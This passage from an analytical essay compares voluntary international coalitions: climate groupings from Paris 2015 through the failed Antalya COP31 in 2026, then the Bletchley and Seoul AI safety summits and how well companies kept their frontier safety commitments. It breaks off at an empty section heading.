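The Marshall Islands is a Pacific state of low coral atolls with a few tens of thousands of people. Around mid-2015, its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, began convening private meetings of ministers from rich and developing countries, usually on the margins of other climate meetings. This was unusual because governments mostly negotiate in the UN climate talks through blocs. The largest bloc of developing countries, the G77 and China, includes both islands threatened by the sea and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, and it can take a common position only where its members agree. In de Brum's meetings, an island minister could look for common ground with a European one without first getting Saudi Arabia's agreement.

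The group went public as the High Ambition Coalition on 8 December 2015, four days before the Paris conference ended, in an announcement by the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined the next day and Brazil on 11 December, but China and India stayed out. The press reported more than a hundred members, a total that came mostly from two existing blocs, the EU's 28 states and the 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The coalition asked for a temperature goal that recognised 1.5°C, a review of national targets every five years and a common system for tracking them.

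The 1.5°C goal predates the coalition. Small island states had demanded it since before Copenhagen, and the Copenhagen Accord called for a review by 2015 that would consider it. The experts who conducted that review reported in spring 2015 that 2°C was not a safe limit. In Paris, the French presidency also insisted on keeping 1.5°C in the text.

The dates fit a more modest claim about the coalition's influence. France's draft of 9 December still listed several options for the temperature goal. The draft of 10 December had nearly the final wording, which the parties adopted two days later. The goal therefore took shape within two days of the coalition's announcement, but France was lobbying opponents at the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two. The latest joiners had little influence on the wording, which was almost settled when Brazil signed up.

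De Brum's most useful contribution was probably to show that the demand for a 1.5°C limit had support well beyond the islands. Before the announcement, opponents could treat it as a request from a few small countries that the others would drop at the end. Afterwards, they faced Europe, the United States and much of Africa, and could no longer claim to speak for developing countries in general. In Granovetter's terms, the private meetings let governments find out who else would act, and the announcement let them act together. The coalition worked inside a negotiation that every party had joined, so its demand ended up in an agreement that also covered China, India and Saudi Arabia.

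### The coal alliance and its pledge

Britain and Canada founded the Powering Past Coal Alliance at the UN climate conference in Bonn in November 2017. Member governments promise to phase out existing coal power stations and to build no new ones, unless the stations capture and store their carbon dioxide. The commitment is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it. The founding declaration stated that the Paris goals required rich countries to stop burning coal for electricity by 2030 and the rest of the world by 2050, but members set their own dates. Germany joined in 2019 with a plan to finish in 2038.

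Both founders had already decided to phase out coal power. The British government had announced in 2015 that it would close its coal power stations by 2025, and Canada had set a 2030 deadline the year before the launch. Several of the first members, including Belgium, Switzerland and Luxembourg, had no coal power stations to close. Belgium had shut its last one in 2016.

*Prospects for Powering Past Coal* (Jewell et al., 2019, *Nature Climate Change*) estimated that these pledges would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly two weeks of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. The estimate counts only what members' power stations would have emitted between their promised closing dates and the dates when they would have retired anyway because of age. The world's existing coal power stations would emit about 150 times as much over the rest of their lives as the pledges would avoid.

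The study also found that members mined and burned less coal than non-members and had older power stations. They were also richer, with more transparent and independent governments. Jewell and colleagues conclude that leaving coal would cost members less than large users such as China and India, and that members could more easily bear the cost.

This self-selection makes any voluntary coalition hard to evaluate. Suppose two countries each have one coal power station that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The first country's station is old and will close in 2028 whatever happens. Its government can join the alliance, promise to close the station by 2030 and keep that promise without avoiding any emissions. The second country's station is new and would run until 2055. Closing it in 2030 would avoid 125 million tonnes but cost the owners 25 years of income, so the government does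 not join. In 2031, the member would have left coal and the non-member would not, so the alliance would look highly effective even though it had changed nothing.

A fair test would match each new member with a similar country that stayed out and compare their policies before and after the date of joining. The best-known later study, *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023), instead put the observed pattern of membership into a model of the world's energy system to see how far the alliance might spread. With current policies, it found less than a 5 percent chance that the alliance would come to cover the whole world. It also found that steelworks and other factories in member countries may burn more coal, because the pledge covers only electricity and the price of coal falls when power stations stop buying it. Because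 the model assumes that members carry out the pledge, it cannot show whether joining changes what a government does.

The 2019 estimate is also old and leaves out Germany, whose coal fleet was far larger than that of most early members, and South Korea, which joined during the Belém conference in November 2025 and still got nearly a third of its electricity from coal. Both pledges were expensive, but in each country the decision at home came first. Germany joined after a government commission had proposed the 2038 date, and South Korea after electing a president who had campaigned on leaving coal by 2040. Membership may still make such a decision harder to reverse, because a later government would have to break a promise to other states as well as to its own voters. However, it did not stop the United States, which joined in 2023 under Joe Biden, from promoting coal again under Donald Trump.

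### From Belém to Santa Marta

The alliance dealt only with coal, and most of its members had little of it. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments agreed on a broader aim, to "transition away from fossil fuels" in their energy systems, but not on how to do it. Brazil, which held the presidency of COP30 in Belém in November 2025, wanted the conference to order a roadmap for the transition.

Brazil sought support for the roadmap outside the main talks before bringing it into them, and more than 80 countries backed it, including Norway and Australia, both large exporters of fossil fuels. The University of Melbourne's *This year's climate talks saw real progress* lists Russia, Saudi Arabia and India among the countries that opposed it. One draft contained three versions of the roadmap, but later drafts left it out. *COP30 decisions*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that negotiators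 heard it was a red line for Saudi Arabia and Russia. IISD, a research institute that records UN negotiations, noted that the presidency then promised to write the roadmap itself and report on it a year later. Colombia and the Netherlands offered to hold a separate conference on the subject.

The Santa Marta climate conference took place in the Colombian port in late April 2026. Crescente (2026), in *Una conferenza sul clima senza gli ostruzionisti* ("A climate conference without the obstructionists"), explains it as a response to the widespread view that consensus makes the UN conferences unfit for the problem. Representatives of 57 countries came. The organisers did not invite the United States. According to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026), the hosts had designed the meeting for open discussion, with no pressure to accept binding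 agreements or deadlines.

Santa Marta produced few decisions. The participants were to draw up national roadmaps for leaving coal, oil and gas, and to report on their progress at COP31 that November. The Colombian hosts called the meeting the beginning of a new global climate democracy. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, judged in *Konferenz von Santa Marta plant Ausstieg aus fossilen Brennstoffen* (2026) that the meeting ended with more tasks than final results. Otchere was also cautious in *Countries must back commitments to transition from fossil fuels with action* (2026), because governments have made many climate promises and done much less than they promised.

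Colombia was an important host because it exports large amounts of coal and also produces oil. Under President Gustavo Petro, it had stopped awarding contracts for new oil and gas exploration, so it was asking other producers to consider a step it had begun to take at its own expense. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to strengthen the oil and gas industry, and Colombia withdrew from the coalition it had founded. The new environment minister argued that the old restrictions had caused gas shortages and pushed some factories to dirtier fuels.

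The initiative survived the loss. Ireland and Tuvalu took over the leadership and plan a second conference for July 2027. But the new conveners have much less to give up than Colombia had, as Jewell and colleagues' findings on the coal alliance would suggest. Ireland stopped burning coal for electricity in 2025 and produces only some gas, and Tuvalu produces no fossil fuels.

### Two presidents in Antalya

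Fossil fuels came back to the UN process at COP31 in Antalya, where Türkiye and Australia shared the presidency. Australia had spent three years preparing a bid with Pacific island states, and many observers expected it to win, but Türkiye refused to withdraw. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had given way to Britain over COP26 and, according to Turkish sources cited in Carbon Pulse's *COP30*, wanted the international standing that comes from hosting.

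The two governments settled the matter at Belém in a short document, UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025).

| Task | Türkiye | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role | President of the conference | "President of Negotiations", serving as a vice-president |
| Before the conference | Logistics and general communications | Consultations with the parties; a preparatory meeting in the Pacific |
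| At the conference | The venue, the leaders' summit and the programme of voluntary pledges | Draft texts and the choice of ministers to lead the talks |

Australia received "exclusive authority in relation to the negotiations". If Australia and Türkiye disagreed, they were to consult until both were satisfied, and the document did not name anyone to settle a lasting disagreement. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who took the job, told reporters that he would have "all the powers of COP presidency" to handle the negotiations, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye wins bid against Australia to host COP31 summit*. But he would not chair the closing session, where a president decides who speaks and whether an objection prevents consensus.

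Bowen issued his first draft of the "cover decision", an optional overall political statement by a COP, on 16 November, four days before the scheduled end. Previous presidencies had often produced theirs in the last days of the conference, a mistake he tried to avoid. In UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026), he said that his team had first worked through 45 submissions, over 500 pages in all, made on behalf of more than 160 countries, and that he wanted to leave time for a real negotiation.

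The negotiating time in Antalya was wasted. *How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment* (Heath, Karp and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with delegates who considered the first draft unrealistic. A second draft circulated on Thursday 19 November, but delegations then saw only fragments for more than two days. The next full text appeared shortly after midnight on Sunday, when the conference was already more than a day late. Meanwhile, the presidency relayed messages between groups and seldom brought them together. Delegations had little time before the closing session to see how the late changes fitted together, whereas the parties in Paris had seen two full drafts, on 9 and 10 December, before the final text on the 12th.

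The shared presidency made this worse by giving discontented delegations a second country to appeal to. Chatterjee and Kung reconstruct the night of 21 November from unnamed sources in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The EU and some small island and very poor states, using the name of the High Ambition Coalition, told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. Negotiators from other developing countries then went to the Australians to demand the opposite. The G77 and China then met the Turks, and one negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over the negotiations.

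Türkiye also had its own policy to promote, a target of raising electricity's share of the world's energy use from about 23 percent to 35 percent by 2035. Heath and colleagues report that Türkiye was willing to trade other items for it. When one country holds the presidency alone, it can decide how much to sacrifice for a target it favours. Here, Türkiye wanted the target most, while Australia, which also supported it, was responsible for finding a text that everybody could accept.

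### The failure of the Antalya Pact

The final cover decision, called the Antalya Pact, recalled the Dubai decision "in its entirety" but did not name fossil fuels, as Goodfellow (2026) notes in *The COP We Need #6*. It included the electricity target and an aim of capturing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, which critics thought would prolong the use of coal and gas. It also promised to triple funding for climate adaptation but gave no baseline or dollar figure.

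Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, opened the item on Sunday afternoon, 22 November. Bowen was not on the podium. The EU asked for the floor almost at once and rejected the text. When Ghana's environment minister began to speak for the African Group, Kurum cut her off after about a minute to finish introducing the pact. The head of the UN climate secretariat came over to advise him, and a live microphone picked up Kurum telling him to take his seat. Jen Iris Allan, a political scientist who was in the hall, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that Kurum did not seem to know how to handle a point of order. The African Group's chair told him that he had "not shown respect to a group of 54 countries". By the time the presidency confirmed that there was no consensus, a vice-president from Azerbaijan had replaced Kurum and Bowen in the chair, according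 to Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026).

Tallberg's theory gives a reason to expect trouble from such an arrangement, because the theory relies on one chair having both private information and control of procedure. In Antalya, Bowen had done most of the listening, but Kurum presided. Heath and colleagues found that delegates agreed a dual presidency does not work.

It is less clear that a single president would have saved the pact. Bowen called the disagreement over fossil fuels "unbridgeable", and *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026) attributes the collapse partly to wars and economic pressures that competed for governments' attention. Lynda Tabuya, Fiji's climate minister, told Bowen that the failure was "not yours to carry". But according to AAP's *Pacific goes it alone as Bowen’s COP31 talks collapse* (2026), the Australian researcher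 Llewelyn Hughes, who attended the summit, thought the result would have been somewhat different if Australia had run the conference alone.

Much the same governments had quarrelled over the same words in Belém a year earlier, under one president. Brazil also dropped fossil fuels from its text, but still got it adopted. It could offer the disappointed side a roadmap written outside the negotiations, and the EU accepted the omission. That offer was presumably less persuasive the second time, because the roadmap already existed and a second text without fossil fuels would have suggested that the Dubai promise was fading. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said before the closing session that no deal was better than a bad one. If he meant it, the EU would no longer accept the omission it had accepted in Belém, and no text could satisfy both it and Saudi Arabia. A more skilful chair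 might have discovered this sooner, but could not have proposed a number between the two positions, as one can with emissions cuts, because the dispute was over whether to name fossil fuels at all.

Kurum also could not easily have declared the pact adopted over the objections, as Espinosa did at Cancún, where she overruled only Bolivia. The objectors in Antalya included the EU, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands, well over thirty countries counting the EU's members separately.

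Accounts differ on how many countries backed them. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked fossil fuel language and a majority that refused a text without it. The evidence for that majority is a letter, supported by about 130 countries, asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment. Allan points out that signing a letter is easy and that far fewer countries went on to object. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support including the roadmap. If both counts are right, at least thirty governments were in both groups, because the conference has fewer than 200 parties. Some probably were, since repeating an old commitment is a smaller step than endorsing Brazil's roadmap. The African Group, for example, was ready to accept the pact and complained mainly about money. A proposal for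 at least $120 billion a year for adaptation had been dropped from the text, and the group's members did not want rich countries to present the failure as a dispute about fossil fuels alone.

The first High Ambition Coalition had also relied on bringing in whole blocs to reach a large number of countries. In 2015 its size helped because the remaining opponents preferred joining to being blamed. In 2026 Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept the wording however many countries supported it, and the coalition's own members broke the consensus.

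The parties did adopt decisions on several other subjects, including the Adaptation Fund and a programme on treating workers fairly as energy systems change. They failed to agree on others besides the pact. Power Shift Africa's *History* names only two earlier COPs that ended without an overall agreement, The Hague in 2000 and Copenhagen in 2009.

### Meeting without the unwilling

After Antalya, several governments and analysts argued for doing more outside the UN talks. *COP31*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that a text every state accepts is the lowest common denominator, so it reflects world politics without changing it. Coalitions can move on to practical questions. Maina Talia, Tuvalu's climate minister, said the Santa Marta group was past debating whether a text mentions fossil fuels and was making detailed plans.

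Voluntary groups in Antalya attracted states that the formal talks could not satisfy. Around 80 countries, including China, signed the electricity target as a separate pledge, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Brazil launched its roadmap at the summit with support from India, Germany and Nigeria, as Jacqueline Peel and Kathryn Bowen write in an analysis republished by allAfrica (2026). India's support is the most notable because it had opposed a roadmap in the formal text a year earlier. Some governments evidently object less to the idea than to a UN decision that others could later hold against them. Chatterjee and Kung report that several developing countries took this position, telling the presidency that it could issue its own declaration but should keep voluntary initiatives out of agreed decisions.

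The weakness of this approach is that supporting a voluntary plan may require as little of India as joining the coal alliance required of Luxembourg. States that would lose heavily from the norm have no reason to attend, and members cannot bargain with them if they are absent. At a COP, a government can at least trade a concession on fossil fuels for one on finance. Countries outside the coalition can also undo some of what its members achieve. If 57 countries burn less oil, its price falls and the rest of the world can afford to burn more. If members that produce oil pump less, other producers can sell more. Both effects depend on the members' share of the market, so a coalition without Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States is at a serious disadvantage from the start.

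Fairness is another difficulty. In *A Fossil Fuel Phaseout?* (2026), an essay on the chances of the Santa Marta initiative, Tom Athanasiou argues that a rapid transition must be very widely accepted as fair to succeed. Some developing countries already doubt that the richer members deserve to lead it. In the meetings that Chatterjee and Kung describe, one negotiator accused the EU of hypocrisy for demanding an end to fossil fuels while turning to Africa for gas. A group that chooses its own members avoids such complaints in its meetings, but it will later need the cooperation of some of the countries that make them.

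Counting supporters does not show that the norm is close to tipping. The roadmap at Belém had 80 or more backers, which passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of states, and the letter at Antalya had about two thirds, yet the words disappeared from both texts. Most of those governments had endorsed a sentence without adopting a policy. The supporters also did not include several states that are critical because they produce so much of the world's oil and gas.

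The coal alliance suggests two better measures of the July 2027 conference than the number of countries taking part: whether any country commits to closing a field or power station it would otherwise have kept running, and whether that country stays in the coalition after an election. Colombia met the first condition in Santa Marta but not the second, since it had withdrawn by mid-November.

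## The first AI safety summits: Bletchley Park 2023 and Seoul 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. Because his government was starting a new forum, it could choose the subject and the guests and write the first draft of any joint statement. The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and South Korea co-hosted a second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024.

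### Why Britain called a meeting

Britain had strong researchers and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but most of the companies building frontier AI were American. A British safety rule would have given those companies little reason to change what they sold elsewhere. The Brussels effect depends on a market as large as the EU's, and Britain lost its vote on EU rules when it left the Union in 2020. Sunak's government had also decided, in a March 2023 policy paper, to rely on existing regulators for now rather than pass a new AI law.

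A week before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) argued that any "London effect" would at first rest largely on Britain's convening power and on setting an example. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that other governments may not accept Britain as an independent arbiter for long, because Britain and the United States share security policies, research ties and most of the leading AI laboratories.

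Other governments were also acting on AI. Seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers and Joe Biden signed an executive order that required some developers to report test results. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credits the summit with spurring these moves. The approaching summit may have sped them up, but the G7 had been working on AI since the spring. Cuéllar was also not neutral, since he attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit.

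### A narrow subject

The British government published its five objectives for the summit on 4 September. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, measures for companies, and joint research. The fifth was to show how safe development would allow AI to be used for good. None of the objectives concerned jobs, discrimination, copyright or surveillance, which governments had argued about for years.

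This choice made a small summit defensible, because only a few countries and companies could build frontier models and most of them could attend. It also made it easier to include both the United States and China, which could both oppose AI-designed biological weapons without agreeing about privacy or free speech. Some critics thought it was the wrong subject. Chatham House reported their complaint that people who warned of extreme risks had not explained how the harm would occur, and were distracting governments from harms that had already begun.

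On 25 October the British government published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. Two days later it published a guide to safety practices for AI companies. On the same day Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies at the British technology secretary's request. Britain had therefore supplied the vocabulary, the evidence and a model of good conduct before anyone arrived. Few of the ministers attending are likely to have had a rival analysis of their own, since many were, according to Cuéllar, the first in their countries to hold a digital portfolio.

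### Inviting China, and a second day without it

Sunak's invitation to China was unpopular in his party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw it. He answered in a speech on 26 October that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, he was treating China as a critical state. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration. CSIS considered this a gain because it gave China and Western governments a common language for the risks.

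About 150 people took part over the two days, but the meeting on 2 November was much smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU, but not China. Leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI also attended.

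Britain handled the usual trade-off between breadth and agreement by convening a large group and a small one on successive days. The larger group endorsed a general statement about risk, and the smaller one discussed testing the companies' next models before release. The drawback was that China had no part in the more practical discussion. Cuéllar's article describes China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as signatories of a joint commitment to testing before release, but none of the four is named in the testing statement. They had signed only the broader declaration, which lists testing among developers' responsibilities.

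### What the Bletchley Declaration settled

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day, according to the Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). Diplomats must therefore have finished the text before the ministers began their discussions. This avoided what happened at Copenhagen, where heads of government had to write an agreement overnight, but it also meant that nothing said at Bletchley could change the declaration.

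The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) carries the names of 28 countries and the EU.

| Question | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | The most capable general-purpose models, and narrower systems that could do similar harm | Any measurable cut-off |
| How dangerous is it? | It could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or loss of control | How likely this is |
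| What must developers do? | They have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Which tests to run, who runs them, and what follows a bad result |
| What must governments do? | Build shared scientific evidence and adopt policies based on risk | Whether to legislate, since approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" |
| What comes next? | Support for a network of scientific research, and another meeting in 2024 | Any permanent organisation |

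The declaration contains no prohibitions, deadlines or penalties. The sentence about catastrophic harm is the most notable, because the United States and China both accepted it when many people still regarded such warnings as science fiction. But agreeing that something could be dangerous commits a government to very little. In Madokoro's terms, the signatories had endorsed a normative idea about how developers should behave, and it was too early to call it a norm. By February 2025, only New Zealand had joined the original signatories.

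Participants did raise more demanding ideas. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis, that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that governments should test models during training as well as afterwards. Participants also debated whether companies should release powerful models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The chair deferred all these questions to later summits. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two.

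### The first institutes

On 2 November the smaller group of governments said they would invest in their own ability to test frontier AI, "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. These commitments did not give governments the right to stop a release or require companies to wait for test results.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced systems and studies their risks. CSIS described the two as complementary. The American institute, inside the federal standards agency NIST, was to write technical guidance that could support regulation. The British one was to focus on research and testing new models, which seven leading laboratories had agreed to let it access before release. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute at the US embassy in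 London on the summit's first day, which gave Washington some of the attention that Britain had worked for.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit was a smaller event for governments. Most governments whose leaders had gone to Bletchley sent ministers to Seoul. The leaders who took part joined by video and adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The text, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the same ten countries and the EU that had met on Bletchley's second day.

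China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported, among them India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. This is better evidence of a Chinese retreat than the absence of China's signature from the leaders' declaration of the previous day, which several accounts treat as one. India, Brazil and most of the other Bletchley signatories are also missing from that declaration, because the guest list was smaller. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that China may have seen the process as too Western. Britain had brought China, a critical state, into the process but could not keep it there for seven months.

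In that statement, the 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, the points where a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first. Governments did not agree on any such thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The companies went further, and sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. They included Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now trades as Z.ai. Brookings guessed that Beijing had allowed Zhipu to sign to test the reaction.

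Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They were to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

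One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests show that a model has reached it, the company must add protections, such as blocking dangerous requests and guarding the model against theft. Under the Seoul terms, if those protections are not enough, the company may not release the model or continue developing it. But the company chooses the threshold, and usually decides whether a model has crossed it and whether the protections are adequate.

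Brookings found these commitments less specific than those made to the White House, which included watermarking AI-generated content, but noted that the thresholds were new. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had just delivered the summit's scientific report, welcomed the commitments and told Tech Monitor that governments would have to add regulation.

### Twelve frameworks and six full promises

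About a month after the Paris deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (still a draft). Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some authors also count IBM and Samsung as failures, so counts of defaulters range from six to eight.

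The list had the same twelve names at the last full count, in December 2025. The following July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. Mistral may have a private one, since it signed an EU code under which companies send their frameworks to regulators.

Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul meeting, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The other nine are the best evidence that the summits changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the eight days up to the opening of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. The EU's code and California's law on frontier AI, which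 both refer to such frameworks, came months later, though companies could already expect European rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had not published frameworks either. Comparing companies that signed with those that didn't has the same weakness as the coal alliance comparison, because companies inclined to publish were also more likely to sign.

The companies promised to do more than publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each of the twelve frameworks contains, and the counts below come from those lists.

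| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Also included conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even the count of nine may be too high, because METR includes xAI, whose final framework dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft.

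That detail comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough review of the frameworks' quality. It scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, since aviation has had decades to learn from its accidents. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

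Some of the weakest scores were for defining how much risk a company would tolerate, which was central to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, mostly because companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. The reviewers worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They disclosed the connection and published the reasons for every score.

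Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to establish. Stelling and colleagues identify one clear breach, in which xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results that its framework had promised. Outsiders mostly depend on the companies' own accounts, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent checks. It notes that Anthropic and G42 have agreed to commission them. The record on the earlier White House commitments suggests that companies belonging to an industry body comply better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, an average score of about 74 percent, and the ten other signatories about 41 percent.

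### The retreat of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, replacing binding commitments, including those on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These four companies were among the six whose frameworks had matched the Seoul promise most closely. The index did not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

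Some of the companies said they could not stop while competitors continued. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the option of a pause in frontier development, but only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. Granovetter's thresholds describe well how publishing a document differs from pausing. A company will publish a document once a handful of its rivals have, because it gives up little by doing so, but it will stop building its main product only if nearly all of them stop. The Seoul summit gave companies a way to publish together but no way to check that the others had stopped.

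By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the companies' explanations are evidence of an emerging norm, as the American explanations about land mines were. But Stelling and colleagues had found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification, so the norm was not strong. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

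Companies still exercise some restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute, they judged some models of early 2026 too consequential to release without firm restrictions, including Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, that June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days. The department used an export-control directive, a form of compulsion unrelated to the promises made in Seoul.

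### From promises to law

California and the EU have both based rules on safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that violate their own frameworks face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, which can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

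These rules require a framework from many of the companies that had promised one voluntarily. They also add duties such as reporting serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But California still lets companies set their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is presumably harder to violate than a precise one.

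Seoul's contribution to this is uncertain. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and Anthropic adopted the first that September, before either summit. The EU had begun work on its AI Act in 2021. The most likely effect of the Seoul commitments was to spread the practice, so that by 2025 lawmakers could require a document that most of the large developers already had. Governments have continued to collect voluntary pledges. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed one on audits and internal controls at the White House in September 2026. Several signed ten further principles in Britain that December.

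### The scientific report and the institutes in 2026

At Bletchley, the governments supported a British proposal for a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair and an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. Bengio's team delivered an interim version in time for Seoul and a full one in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The British government that commissioned the report lost power in July 2024, but the report has continued under three further summit hosts.

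Brookings compares the yearly AI safety report with the work of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, and doubts that such a formal process can keep up with AI. New models can make the report out of date within months. But governments can use it without first accepting anyone's policy, which probably helped it survive when later hosts moved the summits away from safety.

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By then Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had institutes or plans for them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name.

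The work has continued under the new names, mostly through bilateral agreements between institutes and companies. In June 2026 South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which already had partnerships with the United States, Britain and Japan, according to *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information and develop a safety assessment suited to the Korean language. Such agreements give governments knowledge they did not have in 2023. But the agreements require the company's consent, and a country without an attractive market or skilled testers has little to offer in return.

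### What the critics said

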